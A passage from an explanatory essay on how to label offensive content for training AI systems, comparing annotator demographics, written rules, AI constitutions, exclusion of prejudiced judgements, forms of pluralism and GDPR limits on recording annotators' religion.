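Group membership may also be a poor guide to relevant experience. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point harm scale. Half had relevant experience, such as belonging to a minority religion. Their ratings did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.61), though a sample this size could miss a modest difference.

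The researchers also had some participants talk with an AI interviewer about their experiences before rating. This raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 and lowered agreement. Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such guessing should have made the ratings more alike. That argument doesn't apply to the posts about religion, where ratings rose most, from 2.53 to 3.33, without becoming more varied. Only 24 people rated those posts, so the result is tentative.

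Asking targeted groups to do more of the labelling also exposes them to more abuse of people like themselves, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that these groups may get no better service in return.

### Write a rule and train annotators to apply it

A written rule lets people see the standard, predict its results and argue about it. Someone who disagrees with a majority vote by unnamed annotators has nothing specific to dispute. Companies that moderate content already need such rules, and Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

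Somebody still has to judge what the rule should be, and its wording can miss obvious cases. The Twitter definition in the 2017 experiment covered people who "promote violence against or directly attack or threaten" others because of their race, religious affiliation and other traits. The joke attacks nobody for their religion, so the definition doesn't cover it. But a polite "preference" against black doctors is not clearly a direct attack either, so annotators who follow the definition closely might not flag the racist post.

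When the people who wrote a rule find such a gap, they can fix it, for example by adding "or states that members of a group are unwelcome in a job". It is harder to fix a standard that a pool of annotators applies but has never stated. It is less clear who should help write the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can leave out marginalised people's views.

How the question is asked also matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up an online forum policy that prohibited three features in comments. For each of 2,000 comments, 20 people said whether each feature was present and another 20 said whether the comment broke the policy. Any one of the features broke the policy, so the answers should have matched, but people who judged the policy itself found somewhat fewer violations, by an average of less than eight percentage points.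 The gap was 15 to 20 points for similar rules about school meals and pets.

People therefore seem to be somewhat lenient when deciding whether somebody broke a rule. An annotator might agree that the joke disrespects religion and still not want to call it a violation. A classifier trained on answers about features will be stricter than human judges, as Balagopalan and colleagues found in all four of their settings. If a system will enforce a rule, its annotators should judge whether texts break that rule.

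### Written principles for AI feedback

In AI feedback, a language model can pick the preferred response by applying a written principle. This is prescriptive labelling, and it moves the choice of standard from a pool of annotators to the people who write the principles.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a set of principles for its Claude models that describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Anthropic met religious thinkers to help refine the document and trains Claude to critique and revise its own answers against it.

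Consultation exposes developers to more views, but it doesn't settle what they should do when traditions conflict. "Religious communities see priorities differently," Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in talks on common principles for AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) distinguishes pluralism in how developers build a model from pluralism in the values the model expresses. For example, Anthropic could consult every major religion and still write a single principle about jokes that many believers reject.

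A principle such as "Choose the less offensive response" does not specify less offensive to whom, so the judging model's choice also depends on associations from its training. Wording may affect models more than people. When Wessel and colleagues gave four language models the same definitions of bias as human raters, changing the concept shifted the models' ratings more than the human ratings in 15 of 16 comparisons. A few words in a principle could therefore change a large preference dataset, with no individual annotators to disagree.

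### Exclude judgements that rest on prejudice

It seems perverse to count a racist's approval of a racist post as evidence that the post is harmless. The economist John Harsanyi similarly argued that utilitarian ethics should ignore preferences based on malice, envy or sadism. In the invented example, leaving out annotators with racist beliefs would raise the share who flag the racist post to 80% in both populations.

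It is hard to decide which judgements to exclude. Even in Sap and colleagues' 15-post study, racist beliefs account for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts. Excluding everyone with a high score for racist beliefs would discard many judgements that have nothing to do with prejudice, including those about other topics. Annotators could also use the principle to dismiss each other's judgements. A devout annotator might say that people who laugh at the joke are prejudiced against religion, and a non-religious one might say that the devout are prejudiced against unbelievers.

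A fairer method would test annotators' judgements instead of their beliefs. Researchers could show each annotator two versions of a text that differ only in the group they mention. Someone who accepts the post about black doctors but flags the same post about white doctors is applying a double standard. The same test works for the joke. A devout Christian who also flags an equivalent joke about a Hindu god objects to mocking anything sacred, while one who enjoys the second joke objects only when the target is their own faith.

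This test would miss people who accept both versions because they think all speech should be allowed. Unequal ratings do not always reflect prejudice, because the same words can do more harm to a group that faces more discrimination. So the test could identify some judgements to leave out, but somebody would still have to explain why two versions deserve equal treatment.

### Does any answer treat both texts well?

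Suppose a good outcome means flagging the racist post for everyone, but showing the joke to people who would enjoy it and hiding it from people who would find it blasphemous.

| Answer | The joke | The racist post |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the population | Depends on how many people are devout | Depends on how many people have racist beliefs |
| Defer to the target | Toxic if believers count as the target | Probably toxic |
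| Apply Twitter's definition | Allowed | Unclear |
| Exclude prejudiced judgements | Depends on who remains | Probably toxic |

No answer achieves all three aims, partly because a single label for the joke cannot suit both audiences, but a combination of answers comes closer. A written rule could prohibit attacks on people for their race or religion, and members of the groups it protects could help write it and test it on difficult cases. Users or communities could set their own standards for profanity and irreverence that don't break this rule. Fleisig and colleagues similarly recommend that dataset creators state which disagreements they will accept.

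The combination depends on a distinction between insulting a belief and attacking the people who hold it. Many devout people would reject that distinction, because they experience an insult to God as an injury to themselves. Adopting a rule that allows the joke means disagreeing with them about this, and consulting more annotators would not make the rule neutral.

### Three forms of pluralism

A content filter for a shared forum has to allow a post or remove it, but a chatbot can give different people different answers. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a language model to be pluralistic:

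- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Asked whether the joke is offensive, it would explain why many believers find it blasphemous and why others find it harmless. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model reflects a chosen perspective. A user who selects a devout setting would get the clean version of the joke.
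- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a population does. If 40% of people consider the joke toxic, so would 40% of the model's answers.

Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than advice, since a user asking for advice would get one of the population's answers at random. The evidence suggests that ordinary training makes models less pluralistic in this sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers on an international opinion survey with those of Americans, using a distance measure where 0 means identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after the model was trained to follow instructions and human preferences. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen's later dissertation (2025), presents a training method that improves both instruction-following and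 several kinds of pluralism, so the loss does not seem inevitable.

The racist post shows why pluralism doesn't replace the four answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a common prejudice would qualify unless the developer ruled it out. A steerable model could take on a racist perspective if a user asked for one. A distributional model would express racist opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. In each case, the developer has to limit which views the model may express and justify that limit.

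### Religion as protected data

Several of these answers require legally sensitive information about annotators. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats religious belief as a special category of personal data, along with political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under an exception, such as explicit consent or scientific research under EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

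Consent is valid only if people can freely refuse, so a contractor can't easily make a question about religion a condition of paid work. Annotators can also withdraw consent later. If devout annotators refuse more often than others, the remaining sample will misrepresent them. Replacing names with random codes does not remove the legal duties of anyone who can still link the codes to people. Guessing religion from someone's ratings or messages does not avoid the law either, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a protected trait can also fall into the special categories of personal data.

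Weighting annotators to match the population's religious makeup, or deferring to believers, requires knowing each annotator's religion. Excluding people for racist beliefs would require recording attitudes that may count as political opinions. Prescriptive labelling needs none of this data, but without it nobody can check whether devout and non-religious annotators apply the guidelines in the same way.

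A contractor could reduce the privacy risk by storing annotators' religion separately and giving the developer only group totals, such as "seven of ten devout annotators flagged this joke". The developer could then compare groups or weight their answers, but couldn't separate the effect of religion from that of age or politics. The groups would also have to be large enough, because a total for a single devout annotator would reveal that person's answer.
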